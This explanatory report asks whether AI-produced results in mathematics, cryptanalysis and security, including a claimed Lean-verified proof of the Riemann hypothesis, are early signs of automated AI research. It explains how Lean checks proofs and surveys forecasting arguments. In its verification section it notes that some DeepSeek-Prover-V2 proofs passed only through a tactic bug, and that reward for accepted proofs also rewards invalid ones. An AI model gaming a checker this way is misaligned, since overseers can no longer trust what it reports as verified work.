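# Novel AI results in mathematics, cryptanalysis and security as early signs of automated research

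## What a leading indicator is, and how the three fields check their results

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to produce new results in mathematics, cryptanalysis (the study of how to break ciphers and other cryptographic schemes) and competitive security, where people look for exploitable software flaws for prizes, points or pay. These fields are adversarially checked, meaning that a machine, a rival or an opponent tests the claims, and false ones seldom last long. That makes the fields interesting to anyone who wants early warning of automated research, especially automated research on AI itself. In this report, automated research means AI systems carrying research from question to accepted result with little human help.

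On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had made it with the company's model Claude, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One should accept the certificate, and the result is surely some evidence about AI doing AI research. How much it shows depends on facts the certificate doesn't cover: how many other problems Claude had failed to solve, how much of the work was Alpöge's, and whether skill at proving theorems has much to do with skill at improving language models.

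### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the thing one wants to predict. The term comes from economics. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023) distinguishes a leading index, which gives an early indication of turning points in the business cycle, from a coincident index, which tracks the current state of the economy. *Leading Economic Indicators*, a set of lecture slides from the University at Albany, lists what economists look for in an indicator, including a long and consistent lead, few false signals, obvious economic significance and data that isn't heavily revised later. Even established indexes can give false signals. By August 2023 the Conference Board's leading index had been falling for more than a year, but no US recession came in 2023 or 2024.

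A leading indicator of automated research has to change before research is automated. A theorem that arrives after laboratories have automated their research only confirms the change. The indicator also has to be connected to automated research, so that whatever raises one tends to raise the other. Finally, it has to be hard to fake. Economists can mostly ignore this last requirement, since hardly anyone applies for a building permit to influence an economic index, but AI companies gain from impressive results. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that the industry's financial incentives reward quotable achievements on the same metrics that mathematicians have used as proxies for progress.

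The usual candidate for a leading indicator of automated research is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) class capability evaluations as leading indicators of whether AI *could* automate AI research. They separate these from measures of how far companies have automated it, such as how researchers spend their time. They also note that it is unclear how far a higher score translates into faster work in a real organisation, and that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering, with little on generating and ranking research ideas. An open problem, a question with no known answer, looks like a better test in at least one respect, because there is no answer key that could have leaked into a model's training data.

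### From assistance to a full research loop

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. More generally, research involves choosing a question, designing the work, doing it and judging it. AI can take over any part of this to any degree, and several papers define numbered scales for how much it has taken over.

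The scales differ in what they count as the highest level of autonomy. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an AI model for mathematics and search, has five levels for experimental work. At the first, people form the hypotheses and run the experiments while AI completes code or interprets error messages. At the third, AI designs routine experiments but refers major failures and budget changes to people. At the fourth, it plans and runs a series of experiments towards an objective that somebody gave it. It finds the research questions itself only at the fifth. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes a highest level at which a researcher still provides an idea and an outline plan, and checks in from time to time. An agent that works for days on somebody else's question is therefore at the highest level of one scale and the second-highest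 of the other, so "highly autonomous" in an announcement means little unless the reader knows which scale the writer had in mind.

The levels in *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, track how far AI organises, executes and validates the work and closes the research loop, not how often people use it. A laboratory where every engineer uses a coding assistant all day may still sit near the bottom. Another survey, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), puts the limit of reliable work somewhere in the middle as of mid-2026. It reports that systems can produce a complete paper for as little as $15 and do well on structured tasks with good tools, but remain unreliable at novel ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgement.

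A famous theorem tests only part of this loop. Riemann chose the question, and a computer program judged the answer.

### How mathematics checks a claim

The traditional check is slow: a journal asks an expert, called a referee, to read the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, requires formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and wide acceptance before it will consider an award, according to *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证*, from the Chinese news site 科学网 (2026). Tao thinks that referees, besides looking for errors, are part of how other mathematicians digest a result and build on it, and he does not believe that software can replace them in that role.

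Lean is much faster but does much less. It is a language for writing proofs that a small trusted program, the kernel, checks step by step. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large shared library. A person or an AI model then writes the proof, often using tactics, which are small programs that fill in steps. Acceptance ultimately depends on the kernel's check of the finished proof, as *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains, so nobody needs to trust the tactics or the model. Passing the check guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions.

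The obvious gap is statement fidelity: whether the formal statement matches what the informal problem asks. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates it with the textbook theorem that every continuous function *f* on a compact set *K* attains its maximum. A faithful version requires *K* to be nonempty and then asserts

∃*x* ∈ *K* ∀*y* ∈ *K*: *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*),

so that a single point *x* does at least as well as every other. Drop the word "nonempty" and the statement is false, since an empty set has no point at which to attain anything. Swap the quantifiers, to "for every *y* there is an *x*", and it becomes trivial, because one can always take *x* = *y*. Lean will accept a one-line proof of the trivial version, and a reader who looks only for the word "verified" will not notice the difference.

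Such errors are common even in the benchmarks researchers use to grade AI systems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and their offshoots, about 10,000 problems in all. Its automatic checkers reported 4,833 findings. For 398 of them, the checkers also produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or empty, though some of these are the same defect repeated in several copies of a benchmark. Some defects arise from Lean conventions that a mathematician would not expect. On the natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, and so does any number divided by zero. Defects can raise a model's score, because an empty statement is trivial to prove, or lower it, because a false one cannot be proved.

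The formal statement of a well-known conjecture is more likely to be correct than that of an obscure lemma, because many experts have read it. Timothy Chow made this point in a discussion, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, which Rute (2025) opened by complaining that there was no clear guidance on how to verify an important theorem in Lean. A blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), now provides such guidance. It lists four checks: the formal statement has to mean the same as the original conjecture, the code has to compile, the theorem it proves has to be exactly the one stated, and the proof must not depend on a kernel bug. The Riemann proof passed all four checks. Many other AI proofs, including those in a large release by OpenAI in October 2026, had not yet been tested systematically when Buzzard wrote.

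Bugs in proof checkers are still a concern. Lean's manual, in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive. For these it recommends comparator, a tool that builds the proof in isolation and compares the theorem with a statement that a trusted person wrote. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records the repair in July 2026 of a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even when comparator was used. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels in response. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof of its consistency, under heavy human supervision.

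Joachim Breitner, who supervised that work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, point to at least three proofs by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed only because of a bug in a tactic. The two observations are compatible, since the tactic bug lay outside the kernel and the model may have hit it by chance. Training that rewards accepted proofs will also reward invalid ones that the checker accepts. Still, when several independent kernels accept a proof and experts have vetted the statement, the result is about as certain as any in science.

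### How cryptanalysis and security check a claim

Cryptographers publish their designs in full, state the level of security they expect, and invite attacks. An attacker publishes a method and an estimate of the resources it needs, and other specialists check both. These specialists include the designers, who have a strong incentive to find a mistake.

The strongest evidence for a cryptanalytic attack is code that anyone can run. When Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in 2022, then a candidate for a US standard, their program recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core, which settled whether the attack worked. Many attacks need far too much computation to run, or a quantum computer that does not exist, so experts have to check the argument by reading it. Finding no mistake this way is weaker evidence than a program that recovers the key, but experts can find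 errors quickly. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that would have threatened lattice cryptography, a leading family of defences against quantum computers. Within eight days Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error, and Chen withdrew the main claim.

The basic check in security is whether the software's developers can reproduce the flaw by following the report. Contests automate this check by setting up targets and giving a team points when it produces something that only a successful intrusion yields, often a hidden string of text. Companies also pay bounties for reports of flaws after their own staff have confirmed them, which shows that the company thought the report was worth paying for.

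The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announces a fix for a bug in Lean's kernel that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The developers confirmed the bug but said it gave attackers nothing new, since a program that could exploit it already had more direct ways to cheat.

### Correctness, novelty, autonomy and the denominator

A result can serve as a signal of automated research only if it is correct and new, and if we know how much of it the AI did and how many attempts were made. Hulin's bug does well on correctness and fairly well on novelty, since the flaw was still there to fix. The phrase "with the help of" could describe any contribution by the AI, from tidying up a test case to making the discovery. The release note also gives no count of the searches that found nothing, since its purpose is to tell people what has changed in the software.

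A novel result is a correct one that nobody had known, published or privately circulated before. The three fields' checks only partly establish this. Novelty can more or less be assumed for a famous conjecture, because an earlier solution would have been news. An old solution to a minor problem can go unnoticed, though. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that the strength of earlier models seemed to lie in resurfacing long-forgotten proofs from obscure references. Lean accepts old and new proofs alike, and a referee may not recognise an old one. Cryptanalysts compare an attack with the best published one, and bounty programmes commonly refuse to pay twice for the same flaw, so duplicates tend to surface in both fields. A contest with planted flaws cannot show novelty, since the organisers already know the answers.

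Autonomy is how much of a result the AI produced without a human choosing the problem, giving hints, selecting among its outputs or repairing them. No check in any of the three fields measures it. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT on a question about an optimisation method that had been open for 42 years. According to Quanta Magazine, the model kept producing wrong proofs. Ryu picked out the correct steps and fed them back in. He solved a simplified case after about 12 hours of this over three days, and the full result took a few more days. A referee would have had the same theorem to check if ChatGPT had produced the whole proof from one prompt.

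The denominator is the number of problems attempted, including failures. It matters because a weak system with many tries can produce the same headline as a strong one with few. If a system solves one open problem in a hundred, and its makers try 300 of comparable difficulty, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Researchers occasionally publish the count. Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems; it improved slightly on the best known answer in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. More often, as Tao told Quanta Magazine, there are "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Tao adds in his essay that the amount of human help and computing power also often goes undisclosed.

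The results are hard to game, but a company still has control over what it announces and when. It will have great difficulty passing off a false theorem when several proof-checking kernels check the proof. However, it can choose which problems to try and how often, which successes to publish, how to describe the human contribution, and when to announce. Control over the date is a problem because a leading indicator's value lies in moving early. According to Torres, Alpöge noted that the timing of his announcement was subject to a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

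## Why such results might, or might not, foretell automated research

Even if a company disclosed everything about a result, including the failed attempts, and the result was correct, new and almost entirely the AI's work, that would not show whether AI will soon do research on AI. The result is evidence of this only if doing such work is connected to doing AI research, and people who agree on all the facts about the Riemann proof disagree about the connection.

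### The case for a connection

A model cannot have memorised a novel result, because an open problem has no known solution for it to have seen. It may still have taken the key idea from an obscure paper and applied it somewhere new, which would be a weaker form of contamination. But human researchers do this all the time, and it would be odd not to count it as research.

The recent results also came from general-purpose models. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess, so nobody could infer much about scientific research from its win. *Import AI 442* (Clark, 2026) describes a move in mathematics from highly specialised models to general-purpose ones, with Numina-Lean-Agent, a system for writing Lean proofs, as an example. Claude, which Alpöge used for the Riemann proof, also writes software. Whatever makes such a model better at proofs plausibly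 makes it better at other tasks too.

Still, a general-purpose model can have very uneven skills. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, imagines a world where AI solves the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* observes that AI researchers solve domains when they focus on them, "not really by accident". If so, the theorems may mainly reflect where the companies have put their effort.

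AI research also resembles mathematics in how the work is done. In proof search, a model proposes a step, a checker accepts or rejects it, and the model tries again. An engineer trying to speed up a training program works similarly, changing the code, running it, and keeping the change if the program is faster and its output is the same. Williams thinks that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that goes into better models, but adds that nobody knows for sure. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that models that can make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, but rejects the further conclusion that disaster has become more likely.

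### Was the Riemann hypothesis a canary?

Shortly after Alpöge's announcement in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, wrote on X that "over the last three decades" people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams reported the remark in the newsletter Understanding AI, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the whole post. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but was produced by a process that may be able to enrich it further.

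Yudkowsky points out that if people chose the problem beforehand, it is much less plausible that a company is announcing only the problems that happened to be easy for AI.

The published record is thinner than "three decades" suggests. Yudkowsky's post gives no examples. Snider links to only one, an X post that Yudkowsky himself wrote in December 2024, and describes it as naming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. Yudkowsky wrote it nearly two years before the proof.

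Older writing about AI risk also uses the Riemann hypothesis, but as an example of a harmless-sounding goal that a powerful AI pursues with terrible results. Williams recalls Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI credits a similar story to Marvin Minsky. Any hard problem would have worked in these stories, and neither story implies that an AI able to prove the hypothesis must be close to automating research.

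At least one forecast, L Rudolf L's February 2025 scenario *A history of the future*, suggests that such results might not foretell automated research. In it, Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem almost entirely with AI, using a huge search and a few tricks specific to that area of mathematics, but this has "little immediate impact" apart from its effect on the morale of people with mathematics PhDs. A commenter quotes the passage under Jacob Hilton's essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*.

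Naming a problem in advance shows that nobody picked it afterwards, but it doesn't show that solving the problem is an early sign of automated research. Miners who used canaries had good reason to think that gas affected the birds first. The claim that proving the Riemann hypothesis goes together with improving AI rests on Yudkowsky's argument about testing, which is equally strong or weak whether or not anyone named the problem beforehand. Hilton starts from the same fact about testing and draws a very different conclusion.

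### Hilton's argument

Hilton, a former set theorist who works at the AI safety organisation ARC, wrote the essay in 2025, after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He thinks it plausible that for several years around 2030 AI will be vastly superhuman in formal fields but worse than people at most white-collar jobs. He defines "vastly superhuman" as being able to produce, within about two hours, a formal proof or disproof for any problem where a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years.

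He begins with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers therefore need a way to tell success from failure. In mathematics this is easy and automatic, because a problem can have a unique answer and a formal proof is either valid or not. Board games and video games offered similar signals, and AI reached superhuman performance in them with relatively little research. In mathematics, AI has been moving the same way, from struggling with primary-school problems to Olympiad gold in four years.

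Hilton thinks that to go beyond human level, developers also need a supply of machine-generated problems and reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics. The problems must be varied enough to cover the mathematics people care about and graded finely enough to form a curriculum. The translation is needed so that a model can't earn its reward with an argument that only looks convincing. Both seemed to him achievable without enormous expense.

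Most other work can't be checked as easily. Hilton gives the example of managing a small business, where AI was still unimpressive. Coding falls in between, and he suspects that most of the progress there came from easily verified tasks, with some transfer to the rest. For tasks with vague goals or slow feedback, companies may eventually have to collect expensive data from long real-world projects. Setting that up could easily take two to five years or more, whereas the infrastructure for mathematics is essentially in place. As a rough check, he extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which was about 0.01% of world GDP. Two tenfold increases, at four years each, would bring it to only about 1% by 2033.

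Hilton thinks there is a significant possibility that mathematical skill transfers to other areas. But he expects specialist intuitions to matter more and more as models move past human level, and even in people, specialised mathematical ability transfers only to a limited extent.

If Hilton is right, a great theorem is roughly what we should expect from AI trained in the areas where training is easiest. Much the same is true of security, where an attempt to exploit a flaw either works or doesn't, and of cryptanalysis when an attack takes little enough computation to run. In a 2026 follow-up, *The future of human mathematics*, Hilton writes that he may have underestimated the pace of progress, and that superhuman AI for purely formal problems such as theorem proving is likely before the end of the decade.

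However, the essay explicitly sets aside the question about AI research. Hilton assumes for his forecast that AI does not speed up its own development, and argues that superhuman mathematics is plausible even without this feedback loop. He does not rule out that superhuman mathematics would start one.

### The reply that cheap checking helps AI research too

A commenter on the essay objected that Hilton's argument might depend heavily on this assumption, because AI that was superhuman, fast and cheap at anything easy to check would substantially accelerate AI research. The commenter thought such AI could handle many coding tasks and some small experiments, with a decent chance that its skills would carry over further. Fully automating research engineering might by itself make AI progress three times as fast, though this would also require strong performance in some non-formal areas.

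The commenter was very probably Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A later comment in the thread refers to "Ryan", and Greenblatt makes the same argument in similar terms in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026; "SWE" means software engineering). By then he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, when progress was easy to measure.

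Greenblatt's explanation is that easy checks supply the reward in training and later help the AI do the work. It can write its own tests and keep improving its solution against them, so a bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. He thinks performance drops a lot when the AI can't check its own work, even if its developers could check it during training, and drops much less from there to tasks that are hard for anybody to check.

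Less of AI research is easy to check in this sense than a comparison between proof search and engineering might suggest. Greenblatt's examples of easily checked work include writing an optimised version of an experiment from a precise specification, building well-specified internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Much of the work of optimising a full-scale training run is harder to check, because finding out whether a change has worked takes expensive experiments. Most machine-learning research at AI companies needs either costly evaluation or good judgement about what to try and what the results mean. He therefore expects very strong performance on easily checked tasks to give a moderate speed-up, with the companies quickly reaching some other bottleneck. He thinks massive acceleration is likely only if AI is wildly superhuman at such tasks, perhaps because it could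 then get huge improvements from small experiments.

Another commenter under Hilton's essay argued that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer, because the Curry–Howard correspondence matches proofs in constructive logic with computer programs. The correspondence is real, but it applies to programs whose purpose has been stated exactly, and nobody has such a statement for "a more capable language model".

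Another exchange in the thread seems more promising. One participant guessed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind owed their 2025 Olympiad results to AI that could judge ordinary written proofs, rather than to formal proofs. If such judgement keeps pace as models improve, it may well work in other areas that are fairly easy to check, including much software. Mathematics would then be a better indicator of automated research than if all the gains depended on Lean. The respondent, apparently Hilton, agreed about the Olympiad but suspected that an important part of training still depended on known answers, which run out when a model goes beyond what people can solve.

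### Choosing the problem

Someone has to come up with a statement before it can be proved. A commenter under Hilton's essay had the impression from some mathematicians that finding new ideas about what to prove is the big bottleneck, more than proving them. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time. Before the Riemann proof, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Astra, one of the company's models, "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

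The ability to find good questions might lag, on Hilton's argument, because there is no quick and easy way to test whether a question is good. The mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discusses in an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough, which is too slow to provide a useful training signal. An AI that cannot find good questions cannot carry research from question to accepted result, however well it does everything else.

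*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared public accounts of AI results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. Ding trained text classifiers on other papers, for instance to distinguish papers that pose open problems from ordinary ones, and used them to score both groups. The human papers scored 1.09 standard deviations higher on raising further questions (95% interval 0.39 to 1.90), and the AI accounts scored 1.01 higher on resolving the problem. As Ding notes, the study compares how texts present research. A company that has just solved a famous conjecture has good reason to focus on the solution, and the models might have suggested excellent further questions if asked.

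In a 2026 forum post, Thane Ruthenis goes further and calls everything that reinforcement learning on mathematics had so far produced "conceptually stale". Ruthenis takes this as a reason to doubt that current methods will lead to conceptually new research on AI, but concedes that "novel" and "stale" may not be quite the right categories. Results in security would not remove this doubt, because Ruthenis already expects the same methods to produce superhuman hacking.

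The Riemann proof could turn out to be a counterexample. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Williams says the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere.

In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish writer on AI risk, recounts a fellow researcher telling him that AI must lack real creativity because no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies that people have never moved the goalposts so frantically. He has a point, since few human mathematicians have posed a question of that standing. But this leaves open how much problem choice matters for AI research.

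A weakness in choosing problems may matter less in AI research than in mathematics, because the main goals, such as fewer errors at lower cost, are usually given. Greenblatt thinks a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research in which new ideas are not the main constraint, so very fast engineers with unremarkable judgement would speed it up a great deal. People would still supply the ideas. A long proof also involves many smaller choices about what to prove next. Alpöge's letter, quoted by Mowshowitz, credits Claude with some striking ones, though only after Alpöge had guided it to the right setting. On this view, a weakness in choosing problems would delay full automation but not a large acceleration of research.

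### Experiments and computing power

A failed proof attempt uses only the model's computing time. Testing an idea for a better training method requires a training run. Small experiments take little computing power, but their results don't always hold at larger scale, and large ones tie up hardware that the company wants for other purposes. An AI that tried training methods as freely as it tries proof steps would exhaust its computing budget long before it found a good method.

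Greenblatt largely accepts this. To get more out of expensive experiments than the best human experts do, an AI would need research judgement at least as good as theirs, and in April 2026 he thought this was at least several years away at the current rate of progress. He also reports that models often make poor choices even on small research projects. He says he can partly compensate by having them do far more low-value work, though this is practical only when the work is cheap.

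Researchers interviewed in 2024 for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* named reliability, open-ended planning and long-context reasoning among the abilities AI would need before it could automate their work. A proof that runs to millions of lines is good evidence of long-context reasoning but poor evidence of reliability, because Lean catches the AI's mistakes in a proof and no comparable program catches a badly designed experiment.

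One reply accepts that experiments limit progress but denies that they are the only limit. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask the reader to imagine an AI company with as much total computing power as today's companies but fewer researchers and much less time. If this company would make much less progress, then labour and time matter even when computing power is fixed. By the same reasoning, a company with many very fast automated researchers should make much more progress than today's companies.

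This is persuasive against the view that only computing power matters. But adding researchers may not help as much as removing them hurts, since a laboratory that would suffer badly from losing half its staff might benefit only a little from doubling it. More importantly, the thought experiment assumes that AI research is already fully automated. It helps show how fast research would progress after that, but not whether a machine that proves theorems is close to automating AI research.

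Another reply is that mathematics could replace some of the experiments. A commenter under Hilton's essay suggests that superhuman mathematical AI might help explain why deep learning works, so that people could design networks from principles instead of by brute-force trial and error. This would be the most direct route from theorems to better AI, but it is speculative, because nobody knows whether there is a theory simple enough to be of much practical use.

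### Putting the dispute into one formula

Bayes' rule tells us how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

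likelihood ratio = P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*).

Let *H* be the hypothesis that AI will automate AI research within three years, and let *E* be a spectacular theorem from an AI this year. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that *H* has a prior probability of 20%, which gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that *E* has a probability of 60% if *H* is true and 40% if *H* is false. The 40% reflects the fact that mathematical results are easy to check, which makes it easy to train AI in mathematics regardless of progress in other fields. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 and the posterior odds are 0.375, so the theorem raises the probability of *H* only from 20% to about 27%. The table adds two other cases with the same prior.

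| Invented case | P(*E* if *H*) | P(*E* if not *H*) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of *H* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem likely either way | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Theorem unlikely unless research is nearly automated | 60% | 6% | 10 | 71% |
| Theorem very surprising either way | 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 27% |

Hilton's argument gives some reason to think we are in the first case, since it explains how the theorem could be proved without *H*. Yudkowsky believes that methods good enough for the Riemann hypothesis will soon work on AI itself, which suggests we are closer to the second.

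The third case shows that a surprising result is not necessarily strong evidence. Most forecasters did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but the strength of the evidence depends only on the likelihood ratio. Surprise can matter indirectly, if the proof shows that AI in general is progressing faster than one had thought, which makes automated research more probable too. Greenblatt gives roughly this reason for shortening his forecasts after AI did better than he expected on software.

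One cannot multiply the odds by 1.5 again for every new theorem, because the results are not independent. Treating four such results as independent would wrongly raise the estimate from 20% to 56%. If cheap training explains the first theorem, it also makes the second and third likely, whether or not *H* is true, so their likelihood ratios fall towards 1. OpenAI's release of 706 results in October 2026 therefore amounts to far fewer than 706 separate pieces of evidence about AI research.

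Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, though he warned that his guesses were unstable. This change implies a likelihood ratio of a little over 2 for all the evidence he saw between the two estimates. Most of that evidence was closer to AI research than number theory is.

### Observations that would raise the ratio

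The most useful observations would be ones that Hilton's argument does not predict. One example would be an AI finding a better training method within a fixed budget, using no more experiments than a good human team would need. Easy checking couldn't explain this, because testing a training method takes a lot of compute. Nor could it explain success in any research where feedback is slow and the AI gets only a few tries.

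The argument from problem choice would also be much weaker if mathematicians took up an AI's conjectures for their own sake and the conjectures led to further results. Ding proposes tracking whether others reuse AI-generated methods and pursue the questions those methods raise. This is slow, so the evidence may come too late to give much warning.

Developers could also test the connection directly by training two copies of a model, one with the usual reinforcement learning on mathematics and one without, and comparing them on AI research tasks that are hard to check. Hilton writes in his essay that he had not looked at results of this kind. Future theorems would deserve more weight as evidence about AI research if the mathematical training made a large difference, but even a proof of another Millennium problem would be weak evidence if it made none.

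Finally, some evidence comes from inside the AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI as an increasingly integral part of the research pipeline at leading companies, and notes that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. This evidence is much more directly relevant than any theorem, but it is also much easier to present selectively, because outsiders can't check it as they can a proof.

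## Announced results in mathematics, from unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

Most arguments about what AI mathematics means for the future rely on a few results that OpenAI, Anthropic and mathematicians using their models announced between May and November 2026. The six most prominent results differ a lot in how much an expert guided the model and in how other people checked the answer. These differences matter more for forecasting automated research than how famous each problem was.

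### The unit-distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős got slightly more by rescaling the grid, though the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many *n* there is an arrangement with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ pairs, where δ is a positive constant.

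The points of Erdős's grid can be written as Gaussian integers, the complex numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole numbers, and some distances occur between very many pairs of them. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields, and let the degree *f* of the field, which measures its size, keep growing. Roughly, each field yields a set of *N* = *Aᶠ* points in which a typical point is at unit distance from *Bᶠ* others, where *A* and *B* stay fixed and *B* is greater than 1. The number of unit-distance pairs is then about *N* × *Bᶠ*, which equals *N* to the power 1 + log *B*/log *A*. This exponent exceeds 1 by a fixed amount as *N* grows, so the conjecture is false. Golod–Shafarevich theory, an established part of algebraic number theory, guarantees that there are enough suitable fields.

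*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), written to accompany the announcement, gives a tidied proof in which the surplus is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. A refinement by Will Sawin, one of the nine authors, raises the surplus to 0.014.

OpenAI says that it was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems, with no special machinery for searching through proof strategies. The model generated the mathematics in one shot, according to a footnote by Alon and colleagues, and people then worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. One of them, Daniel Litt, knew the number theory involved and soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. OpenAI does not say how many problems were in the collection or what the run cost. There is some protection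 against cherry-picking, because Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, had already put this one on a list of his ten favourites on 16 April, to rebut the idea that Erdős's problems were all trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not as soon as a month later.

Litt writes in the companion paper that this is the first autonomous AI result he finds "exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator". OpenAI does treat it as a leading indicator, and predicts that AI will soon take a serious role in the creative parts of research, "most importantly AI research itself". It reasons that a model that can keep a long argument coherent and connect distant fields will be useful elsewhere. That is plausible, but the result doesn't test it.

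The remarks by Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, are more useful for judging how hard the problem was. Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had *proved* Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof would have seemed to him to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try number fields of increasing degree. He guesses that the series is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled a related Erdős problem. Even so, he would have recommended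 the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and he bets that progress will not level off soon.

Sawin's explanation for why nobody had found the counterexample is that generalising Erdős's grid in the natural way, to one fixed number field, gives the same bound whichever field you choose, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and had thought of fields of increasing degree, but he found them "a very scary dynamic" that takes up much time and often doesn't work out. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine authors, combining their expertise, would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

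If Wood is right, the model's advantage came largely from its breadth and from working on an approach that was unlikely to succeed. This would also help in AI research, but only where such approaches are cheap to test, and training runs are expensive.

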